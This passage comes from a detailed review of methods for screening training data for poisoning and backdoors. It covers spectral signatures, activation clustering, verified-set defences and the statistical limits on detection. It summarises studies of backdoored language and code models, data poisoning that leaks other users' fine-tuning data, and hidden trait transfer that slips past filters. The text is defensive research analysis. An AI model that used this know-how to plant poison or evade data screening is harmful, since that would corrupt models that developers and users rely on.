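| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| PatchCore, CFA and EfficientAD | about 0.5 | – | – |

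TRACE works with a trained object detector, and its figures come from its own publication. PAD looks for image regions that don't fit their surroundings. The other methods come from factory inspection, where pictures of the same product look nearly alike. PaDiM uses Mahalanobis-style distances and PatchCore uses nearest neighbours. PatchCore needed more than 100 GB of memory on the public collections, so Liezenga and colleagues gave it only 5% of the training images. They gave PaDiM 10% of MS COCO. These cuts may partly explain the low scores of PatchCore and PaDiM, although Liezenga and colleagues think the main problem is the variety of the scenes.

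The result depends heavily on patch size. With the standard window, AUROC fell to 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide and 0.53 for those 15 pixels wide. A smaller window raised the 15-pixel figure to 0.83, but no window raised the 10-pixel figure above 0.63. The team doubts that patches this small can poison a model, but in its own attack tests on the newer of two object detectors, with 30% of the training images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, at 39%.

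It isn't clear how much the patches mattered in those attacks, because the models often misclassified clean images in the same way. The wrong labels may have caused most of the misclassifications. With 20% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time, so an attacker would need to corrupt a large part of the dataset. An ordinary label check might then catch the attack without any anomaly score.

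Half the images in the detection test were poisoned, a far larger share than would be expected at intake. On VOC2007, AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly. Suppose that meant it caught 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. If 250 images in a million were poisoned, it would flag about 50,000, of which about 0.5% would be poisoned. The team added all the patches digitally and did not test whether removing the flagged images produces a safer model. They don't expect AutoDetect to work well on poison that isn't a patch.

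### A success with source code

Perplexity worked much better in a test on program code. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, used four datasets of 21,854 to 251,820 training examples in C, Java and Python. They poisoned 1% of each with triggers such as the letters "rb" added to a variable name or a line of code that never runs.

The detector KillBadCode uses a very simple language model that predicts each token from the three before it and needs only about 2,000 clean code snippets for training. Like ONION, KillBadCode deletes one token at a time and records how much the perplexity falls. But many harmless tokens also look odd in a particular snippet, so it adds up the falls for each token across the entire dataset. A trigger appears in hundreds of snippets and is out of place in most of them, so its total is large. KillBadCode then removes every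 snippet that contains any of the ten tokens with the highest totals.

KillBadCode caught all the poisoned snippets in each of the 20 combinations of dataset and trigger. Sun and colleagues report that its false-positive rate averaged 8.3% and ranged from about 1% to 23%. On the C dataset, ONION caught an average of 25% of the poison and flagged 69% of the clean code. Cleaning that dataset with KillBadCode reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 34%, close to the 31% for a model trained without the poison.

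The simple model also did better than large ones. In one test on the C dataset, it had a false-positive rate of 3.8% and took 20 minutes. Replacing it with CodeLlama, a large language model for code, raised the rate to 93% and the time to over 21 hours. Sun and colleagues think this is because a large model uses so much context that one strange token hardly affects its predictions.

Sun and colleagues report precisions (the share of flagged snippets that are poisoned) of 78% to 100%, but they seem to have calculated these figures for about equal numbers of poisoned and clean snippets. With 1% poisoned and a false-positive rate of 8.3%, only about one flagged snippet in nine would be poisoned. Reviewers would still have an easier job than with most outlier scores, because they could start with the list of ten suspicious tokens instead of reading thousands of snippets.

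## Screening with a trained model or verified examples

None of those outlier scores uses the model that the organisation plans to train, and some poisoned examples stand out only inside such a model. In the carmaker's photographs, a small yellow sticker changes a few pixels, while weather, lighting and camera angle change nearly all of them. But if every picture with a sticker is labelled "speed limit 50", the sticker reliably predicts the label. A network trained on these pictures learns to respond strongly to the sticker, so the poisoned pictures can end up far from the others in the network's internal numbers.

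*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. The detector failed on raw pixels but worked on the output of a later layer of the network.

An organisation can therefore train a trial model solely to examine the data. The trial run takes place inside the quarantine area and is the one exception to the ban on training jobs there. The trial model may contain a working backdoor, so engineers should keep it in quarantine and delete it once they have the numbers they need.

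### Spectral signatures

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, pass every record with that label through the network and save its representation *R*(*x*ᵢ), the list of numbers that a late layer produces.
3. Subtract the label's average representation, *R̄*, from each list.
4. Find the direction *v* along which these centred lists vary most. Mathematically, it is the top singular vector of the table that has one centred list per row.
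5. Score each record by its squared projection onto that direction: *s*ᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)²
6. Remove the highest-scoring records from every label, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned records, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The method works because a poisoned group stretches the data in one direction. If a share *e* of the records with one label is poisoned, and their average representation is a distance Δ from that of the sound records, the poison adds a variance of *e*(1 − *e*)Δ² along the line between the two averages. Roughly, *v* turns towards the poison once this added variance exceeds the natural variance, σ². Rarer poison must therefore be further from the sound records, with Δ at about 4.6σ for 5% poison and about 32σ for 0.1%.

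Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to a class of 5,000. In the worst of their main tests, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Even so, after retraining, the network assigned only 2.0% of marked test images to the attacker's class, down from 74.2% and close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. They also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to test whether more natural variety would hide the poison, but the filter still removed all the poisoned images.

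The algorithm can't be used to establish that a dataset is clean, because it removes images whether or not any are poisoned. If an engineer assumes at most 250 poisoned images, the algorithm removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If that assumption is correct, at least 3,500 of the removed images are sound, and all 3,750 are sound if the dataset contained no poison.

### Activation clustering

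In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tested a case very like the carmaker's. They added a picture of a sticky note to images of stop signs and labelled the images as speed limits. The network recognised ordinary speed-limit signs by their usual features, but it recognised the poisoned ones by the features of a stop sign plus the note. Its activations, the numbers in its last hidden layer, therefore differed between the two groups.

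The method collects the activations for each label, compresses them to a few dimensions and uses k-means to split them into two clusters. In the team's tests, k-means put poisoned and sound records in different clusters more than 99% of the time. But k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the engineer needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison:

- Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves. A class of 5,000 images with 500 poisoned ones should instead split into about 4,500 and 500.
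- The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. The team suggests treating a class as clean if it scores below a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15.
- The engineer can train another network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If it labels 480 of 500 supposed speed-limit signs "stop" and only 20 "speed limit", the cluster is probably poison.

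The last test also reveals which class the poisoned images came from, but it requires another training run. Looking at the pictures requires no further training. In the road-sign test, a mosaic of the small cluster plainly showed stop signs with notes on them.

### The 2018 methods in recent tests

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on small chest X-rays. The attack put a white square near the corner of some images and changed their labels to one target class. These are averages over five training runs, where an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

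| Dataset | Share poisoned | Backdoor success | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Activation clustering, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

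Both methods fail in the bottom row, even though there is more poison to find, probably because they rely on poison being a minority within its class. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 moves 5,000 images into a class that already had about 5,000, so half the class is poisoned. Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of the class, and so flagged nothing. At 5%, the poisoned share of the class is 33%, just under the limit. Spectral scores fail at 10% because the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it.

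Counting the labels would have exposed this attack, because the target class had 10,000 images and the others about 4,400 each. The results on clean data are more worrying for everyday use. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged nothing in three runs but wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, so an engineer who trains a single trial model could get either result.

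Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise program code, using three kinds of trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In six of the nine cases, the usual settings did worse than the best of the 28 settings tried. With one trigger at a 5% rate, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after cleaning with the usual settings and 4.3% of the time with the best ones. A defender couldn't pick the best settings this way, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger.

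The best number of directions depended on the rate. At a 1% rate, using ten or more instead of one to three cut average attack success from 98% to 11%, but at higher rates, fewer directions did slightly better.

The detection rate was also a poor guide to protection. Across all settings, its rank correlation with protection was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and a filter removes 15% of the records, including 90% of the poisoned ones, about 1.2% of the remaining records are still poisoned. In these experiments, 1% was enough for every attack to succeed every time.

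Poison without a visible trigger or a wrong label is harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most class pairs tested, even when the search was limited to the poisoned class. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that activation clustering often depends on an explicit trigger.

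### Screening by loss or effect on accuracy

A model's loss on a record measures how badly it predicts the label. A common version is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the recorded label. The loss is 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Wrong labels tend to produce high losses, so one approach is to train a model, drop the records with the highest loss, and train again. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list several defences that limit the influence of high-loss records in this or similar ways.

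The losses of backdoored records, by contrast, often fall quickly, because the trigger is such an easy clue that the model learns these records early. A filter for backdoors therefore looks for unusually low losses in the first few passes through the data. The engineer has to know which kind of poison to expect, because a filter that removes high-loss records to catch wrong labels may miss backdoors, and vice versa.

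In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) used several scores to pick the 100 most normal-looking images from each class of a poisoned CIFAR-10, then counted how many of those from the attacked class were clean. When the attack used wrong labels, 83.3% of randomly chosen images were clean, compared with 69.0% of those chosen by a filter that treats low loss early in training as a sign of poisoning. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, the same filter gave 82% clean images, compared with 90% for random choice. It did slightly better than random choice against Poison Frogs, a clean-label targeted attack. Spectral scores did better than random choice against Narcissus and worse against Poison Frogs.

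Another approach is to measure how a batch affects accuracy. The carmaker could train one model with a supplier's photographs and one without them, then compare the two on photographs that neither was trained on. If the supplier mislabelled thousands of signs, the model trained with its photographs should be less accurate. The test takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten suppliers this way requires 11 training runs, and judging single records requires about as many runs as there are records.

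Like any ordinary accuracy test, it also misses most backdoors, as Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2018. In one of the spectral-signature experiments, a backdoor worked 99.8% of the time, yet the model scored 92.60% on ordinary test images, compared with 92.67% for a model trained on clean data. Poisoned data can even raise the score. Le and colleagues found that one code model scored 18.69 on clean test data when trained on data that was 1% poisoned, and 17.69 when trained without the poison. A rule that accepts any batch that improves the score would have accepted the poisoned data.

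### Verified sets and hidden contamination

A defender can also use a verified set, a small group of individually inspected records, to judge the rest of the data. The defender then doesn't have to assume that most of the data is sound, but the verified set itself has to be clean.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, write that five such defences collapse once less than 1% of the verified set is poisoned. They cite Zeng and colleagues, whose abstract makes nearly the same claim. The measurements behind it are less uniform:

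| Defence | Poisoned records in the verified set | Measure | Clean verified set | Contaminated verified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Detection rate (higher is better) | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.8% | 62.7% |
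| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy (higher is better) | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Only the I-BAU test used less than 1% contamination. The MW-Net test used 20%, and MW-Net was still more accurate than no defence, which reached 70.0%. The claim that "five defences collapse below 1%" is therefore an overstatement, though all five got worse.

Of the five methods, only the frequency detector sorts individual records into poisoned and sound, so it matters most for intake, but a single bad image among 100 made it useless. MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU inspect or repair already trained models, and MW-Net adjusts how much each record counts during training.

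Careful inspection may not keep the verified set clean. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies to examine CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which had been poisoned using 16 kinds of attack. The inspectors missed about 8% of images with only a wrong label and 11% of those with both an altered picture and a wrong label. When only the picture was altered, they missed more than 86%, hardly better than guessing. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

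If 1% of a dataset's records have alterations of this last kind and equally skilled inspectors approve 100 records, the chance that at least one of the 100 is poisoned is about 61%, compared with 63% for 100 records picked at random. People might do better with larger images, since those in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide.

META-SIFT is the team's own method for finding a clean set without inspectors. It searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Poisoned records differ from sound ones, so a model trained only on sound records should predict poisoned ones poorly. Trying every split is impossible, so META-SIFT gives each record a weight between 0 and 1, which it adjusts during training. It then keeps the highest-weighted records in each class. The team reports that the selected sets were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks.

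### Learning from verified poison

Han and colleagues suggest that a defender who finds poisoned records during inspection should use them as well. Their method, SAGE, needs only 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on another collection called CIFAR-100, turns every image into an embedding. The method then gives each unverified image *i* a score between 0 and 1:

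*g*ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(*τ* cᵢⱼ) *y*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*τ* cᵢⱼ)

Here *j* runs over the verified images, cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images *i* and *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean. The constant *τ* controls how much weight the closest images get. An image with a score of at least 0.5 is removed from the training set.

Suppose *τ* is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to the two clean images in its class and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. Its score is 0.98, so it is removed. The result is sensitive to *τ*, which the paper lists as 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another for what seem to be the same settings. At 3.5, the image would score 0.47 and be kept.

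The first tests used three clean-label attacks, each aimed at one chosen test image, with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. Attack success was 75% to 100% for two of the attacks and 15% to 35% for the third without a defence, and fell to between 0% and 5% with SAGE.

Models trained from scratch on the cleaned data lost about five percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with Deep k-NN, a rival method that removed only about 200 to 240 images, so the removals probably don't explain the whole drop.

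The team also tried four clean-label backdoors that poisoned 1% of the training set. They compared SAGE with activation clustering and three newer methods. SPECTRE (2021) strengthens spectral signatures with robust estimates of centre and spread. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean records so that the model can fit only the poison. FLARE clusters activations from every layer. The table gives attack success after cleaning and retraining:

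| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% | 34% |

Activation clustering was very effective against Narcissus but ineffective against the other three attacks. FLARE discarded so much data that model accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%, though it otherwise looks best. SAGE kept accuracy above 92%, but attacks still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time, which is a serious problem.

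On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the 250 poisoned images. Attack success fell from 30% to 10%, or from six successes to two in 20 trials.

The choice of clean examples strongly affected how many sound images SAGE removed. In one comparison, it removed about 180 to 220 with verified clean images spread evenly over the classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 with clean images drawn at random.

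Finding two poisoned records to start with may be the hardest part. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an inspector who never makes a mistake must examine about 200 random records to find two. If 250 records in a million are poisoned, that rises to about 8,000. Han and colleagues point out that forensic work after an incident can supply such examples, but a buyer of a new dataset has usually had no incident yet. The method also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the verified poison. An attacker could make the poisoned records more varied. Han and colleagues did not test this, or the effect of a poisoned image among the verified clean ones.

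### Data without labels

Spectral signatures and activation clustering group records by label, but much of the data for foundation models has no labels. The training set for the image model DINOv2, for example, was built by starting from trusted photographs and automatically retrieving similar ones from 1.2 billion web images, for a total of 142 million. This is a form of self-supervised data curation, in which a model selects the data without human labels.

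In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) propose a check for such data. They computed embeddings with an existing model, ImageBind, and trained ordinary classifiers to separate 500 normal images from 500 altered ones. The best was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups. It classified every held-out image correctly, even when trained on only 100 of the 1,000 images. They then tested the classifiers on 176,200 images, and the support vector machine again did best.

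These results are weak evidence about poisoning. The altered images came mainly from a method for fooling an already trained model. Gupta and Passerone did not train a foundation model on them, so the experiment can't show that the images would have done harm as training data or that removing them would have helped. The classifiers had also been trained on examples of the main attack. They were less successful on images from Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a model.

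### Cost and scale

Training a trial model can take as much computation as training the real one. For CIFAR-10, that took Zeng and colleagues about 90 minutes on one graphics processor. The code experiments took 1,260 processor-hours for 252 combinations of attack and settings, or five hours each. For a large language model, a full trial run could double the computation needed for training. A smaller trial model would need less, but it might not learn the same backdoor. SAGE reduces the computation by training its embedding network once, which takes 30 minutes, and can then check 50,000 images in four minutes. But the SAGE paper warns that the embeddings may not work as well on medical images, and it reports no tests on text.

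In most of these experiments, the poison was also a far larger share of the data than an attacker may need. In earlier work on language models, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If those were in a group of 10 million similar documents, the variance formula for spectral signatures would require them to lie about 200 standard deviations from the rest. The engineer would also need a way to divide unlabelled text into groups, and would then have to guess how many documents to remove.

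Fine-tuning sets are smaller and easier to manage. Le and colleagues tested spectral signatures on a code model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1% poisoned data. With settings tuned to the attack, the method cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another, but a third trigger still worked every time.

*GradSentry* (2026) describes a method for detecting poisoned records in data used to fine-tune language models. It computes each record's gradient, which shows how that record would change the model, and measures the entropy of the gradient's singular values. In the paper's tests, poisoned records had higher entropy than clean ones, so the method needs neither class labels nor clusters. It sets its threshold from the data. But computing a separate gradient for every record can take a lot of memory, and the experiments did not cover pre-training.

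## Poisoned data that looks ordinary

All the checks described so far look for some difference between poisoned and clean records, such as an extreme value, a strange word or a shared direction in a trained network's internal representations. If an attacker keeps that difference small, even the best possible check can catch only a small share of the poisoned records.

### The limit on testing single records

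Suppose a check looks at one record at a time and either flags it or lets it through. Let *A* be the set of all records it would flag. Its detection rate is *P*₁(*A*), the probability that a poisoned record falls in *A*, and its false-positive rate is *P*₀(*A*), the same probability for a sound record. The total variation distance, which earlier measured how far a mix of hospitals was from its target, is also the largest gap that any set can produce between the two probabilities:

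TV = max |*P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*)|, taken over every possible set *A*

The check's own set is one of these, so its gap can't be larger than the maximum:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If the distance is 0.05 and the organisation accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can't exceed 6%. Such a check would find at most 15 of 250 poisoned records in a dataset of a million, and would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

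*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper about AI agents that try to improve themselves, points out that the relevant distance between poisoned and sound data is the distance in the data the detector receives. If the carmaker's poisoned stop-sign photographs have the same file sizes and brightness as the sound ones, a check that uses only those properties can't tell them apart. A check that receives each photograph with its label could do much better, because few sound photographs show a stop sign labelled "speed limit 50".

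Engineers can therefore raise the ceiling by giving a check more information. They usually can't calculate the ceiling, because they don't know what an unknown attacker's records will look like. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves that no single backdoor detector works against every attacker, except when the data can take very few values. Detectors can still work in specific cases, but each one depends on an assumption about the attack.

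### Pooling records from one source

Small differences between two distributions become detectable with enough records. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting AI-written essays, cites a result that reliably detecting a distance of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent records, or about 400 for a distance of 0.05. The result assumes that the tester knows both distributions.

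Suppose half of all unpoisoned road-sign photographs were taken before noon, but 55% of a dishonest supplier's were. An engineer can learn almost nothing about a single photograph from its time of day, but can count the morning photographs in a whole delivery and flag the supplier if the count is higher than in 99% of honest deliveries. This test would catch the dishonest supplier about 36% of the time with 400 photographs, 79% with 1,000 and 98% with 2,000.

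These figures apply only if all of the supplier's photographs are poisoned. If only 1% are, and the rest have the usual mix, the distance shrinks to 0.0005, and the engineer needs 10 million photographs to get the same reliability as with 1,000 before. Pooling therefore works best when the provenance record shows which data came from the same supplier, contractor or account. An attacker can evade the test by spreading the poison over hundreds of accounts. The test also doesn't identify which photographs are poisoned, and an honest supplier whose staff prefer to work in the morning would fail it too.

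### Poison that passes anomaly filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poisoned records can harm simple classifiers without looking unusual to anomaly filters. They tested five filters, including ones based on distance from the class average, distance from the nearest neighbours, and loss. Despite the filters, adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

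Two of the failures have familiar causes. Coordinated records are close neighbours of one another, and a model may fit poisoned records well once it has trained on them. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit faults that arise independently, such as noise. However, their attacker had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They also acknowledge that a human expert might have found the poisoned records odd.

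Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the price of a house. They used four public datasets and varied how much weight the attacker gave to staying hidden. For each defence, they calculated a gain:

gain = (error without the defence − error with it) / error without it

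If the error is 0.20 without a defence and 0.25 with it, the gain is −25%. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences had a negative gain, so the organisation would have been better off without them.

One of these defences, TRIM, applies loss filtering repeatedly. Enough poisoned records can shift the model so far that the clean records have the larger errors, and TRIM then discards those instead. Several of the defences also need the share of poisoned records as an input, and a real defender doesn't know that share in advance.

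The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage to an undefended model, so some of the negative gains come from defending against a fairly small threat. The poisoned share of the data was often large as well. The team's own defence, BayesClean, which accounts for the model's uncertainty about each prediction, was most useful when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. That much poisoning could happen with a fleet of identical sensors that share a security flaw, the kind of case the team had in mind, but it is less likely when data comes from many unrelated suppliers.

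Similar attacks work on world models, which predict what will happen next so that a robot can plan its actions. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered a small share of the fine-tuning data while keeping prediction errors close to the model's normal level. The robots' performance fell sharply, and the poison evaded a TRIM-style defence and two kinds of data screening. Nobody had adapted these defences to the attack, and in the main tests the attacker had full access to the original model.

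### A fixed number of documents

Until recently, researchers usually described an attacker's reach as a percentage of the training data. If that were the right measure, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

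The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 on models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

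This makes checks based on proportions less effective for large batches. In a batch of *n* records, 250 poisoned ones can cause a shift of at most 250/*n* in any field. As *n* grows, this limit falls faster than the KS threshold, which is about 1.92/√*n* for a reference set of the same size. The shift can exceed the threshold only if the batch has fewer than about 17,000 records.

Reading a random sample has the same problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 documents, reviewers must read about 12,000 documents out of a million, or 12 million out of a billion. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents leaves 25 of the 250, probably too few for this backdoor, but an attacker who plants 2,500 would still have 250 left.

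However, the team didn't test whether the poison could pass a filter. Each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens, so a perplexity check might well have found it. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

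### Ordinary questions from the crowd

Many companies fine-tune models on conversations that users contribute. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes examples to make the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' examples. In their main test, they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a collection of mathematics problems. The attacker then questioned the fine-tuned model and saw only its written answers.

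One model with 14 billion parameters revealed 2.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word without poison, and 8.4% with the 100 poisoned examples. The effect varied a lot. For another model on the same data, the figure rose only from 2.3% to 2.8%.

Furukawa and Oprea ran three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses, and on both together, and set each detector to flag 2% of the examples. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example. Five of these ten checks found no poison, so the paper's statement that "most" found none is slightly too strong.

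The best setting, a detector called CVDD applied to the responses, caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another setting had a nominal detection rate of 40%, but it counted repeated instructions only once, and only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The language-model judge caught 4% of the poisoned examples.

These filters look for garbled, harmful or off-topic text, while the poisoned examples were harmless and mostly about ordinary mathematics. CVDD might still help a human reviewer. It flagged roughly 100 examples, more than a third of them poisoned, and the poisoned ones were similar in form. A reviewer who noticed the pattern could search the rest of the dataset for it, though Furukawa and Oprea didn't test human review.

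### When the source of the labels is the weak point

Developers of malware detectors often let existing antivirus programs label their training files. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, 2026) exploited this by making small changes to files so that antivirus programs labelled them wrongly. The changed files still looked much like the originals to a machine-learning detector, so a detector trained on them learned to misjudge the originals.

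The researchers chose 60 target files, half malware and half benign, and added 100 poisoned files for each. The poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training set. The researchers labelled a file as benign only if all 13 of their antivirus programs agreed. Eight types of detector then misjudged 92% of the targets on average, while their performance on other files hardly changed.

Yang and colleagues next tried six defences, including spectral signatures and a filter based on loss. Five of them removed the most suspicious 5% of the files with each label. If there were similar numbers of malicious and harmless files, a perfect ranking would have removed all the poison. But after each of the six defences, the attacks succeeded between 82% and 87% of the time on average. The best single result came from the loss filter, which reduced the attack success rate against one type of detector from 100%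 to 55%.

The filters rely on poisoned files forming a group with unusual features. Here the files had ordinary features but wrong labels, which came from a source the developers trusted. Better provenance records could therefore help more than another outlier score. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, separating public submissions from trusted collections, and checking files whose labels suddenly change. They also suggest limiting the number of very similar files, since the 100 poisoned files for a target were all variants of one file. They did not test these measures, and they assumed in their experiment that the attacker's files reach the training set.

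### Traits that pass through filtered data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered out every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining answers sometimes picked up the teacher's preference, although the data never mentioned an animal.

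The effect seems to need a teacher and student built on the same base model. It almost disappeared when a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further limits in models with public weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the team fine-tuned all the weights.

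The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their explanation may not cover the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues also found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

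*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack with fewer restrictions, which used answers to 52,000 everyday requests instead of numbers. The teacher wrote short answers while instructed to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The team then deleted every answer that a language model or a list of about 100 search patterns flagged for any trace of the target. The remaining answers looked like plain, concise replies, but students trained on them still came to favour the target, even when the student and teacher came from different companies.

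The team tested 11 defences, apparently including a control that deleted 10% of the records at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked for a favourite, such as its favourite religion. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
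| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Language-model judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from rewriting and from the informed judge marginal. That understates the effect of rewriting, which cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%, but none of the defences worked for all four targets.

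The word-frequency filters and language-model judges caught less than 6% of the poisoned records. The basic versions wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean records, so these filters could hardly tell poisoned records from clean ones. The distance between the distributions may still be greater than zero, because another check might detect a difference that these missed. The classifier in the last row sorted records into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

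Such a weak signal is a poor basis for deleting single records, but added up over thousands of records from one supplier, it might be enough to reject the whole delivery. Draganov and colleagues did not test this, and they trained their classifier on examples of the same poison, which a buyer wouldn't have.

In most of these tests, every record in the dataset was poisoned. That could happen if a company buys a complete fine-tuning set from one dishonest supplier, but not if an outsider slips a few records into a large collection. When the team mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of records that were poisoned, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors, where success depended on the number of poisoned records. A limit that protects against one kind of attack may therefore not protect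 against another.

### What screening still achieves

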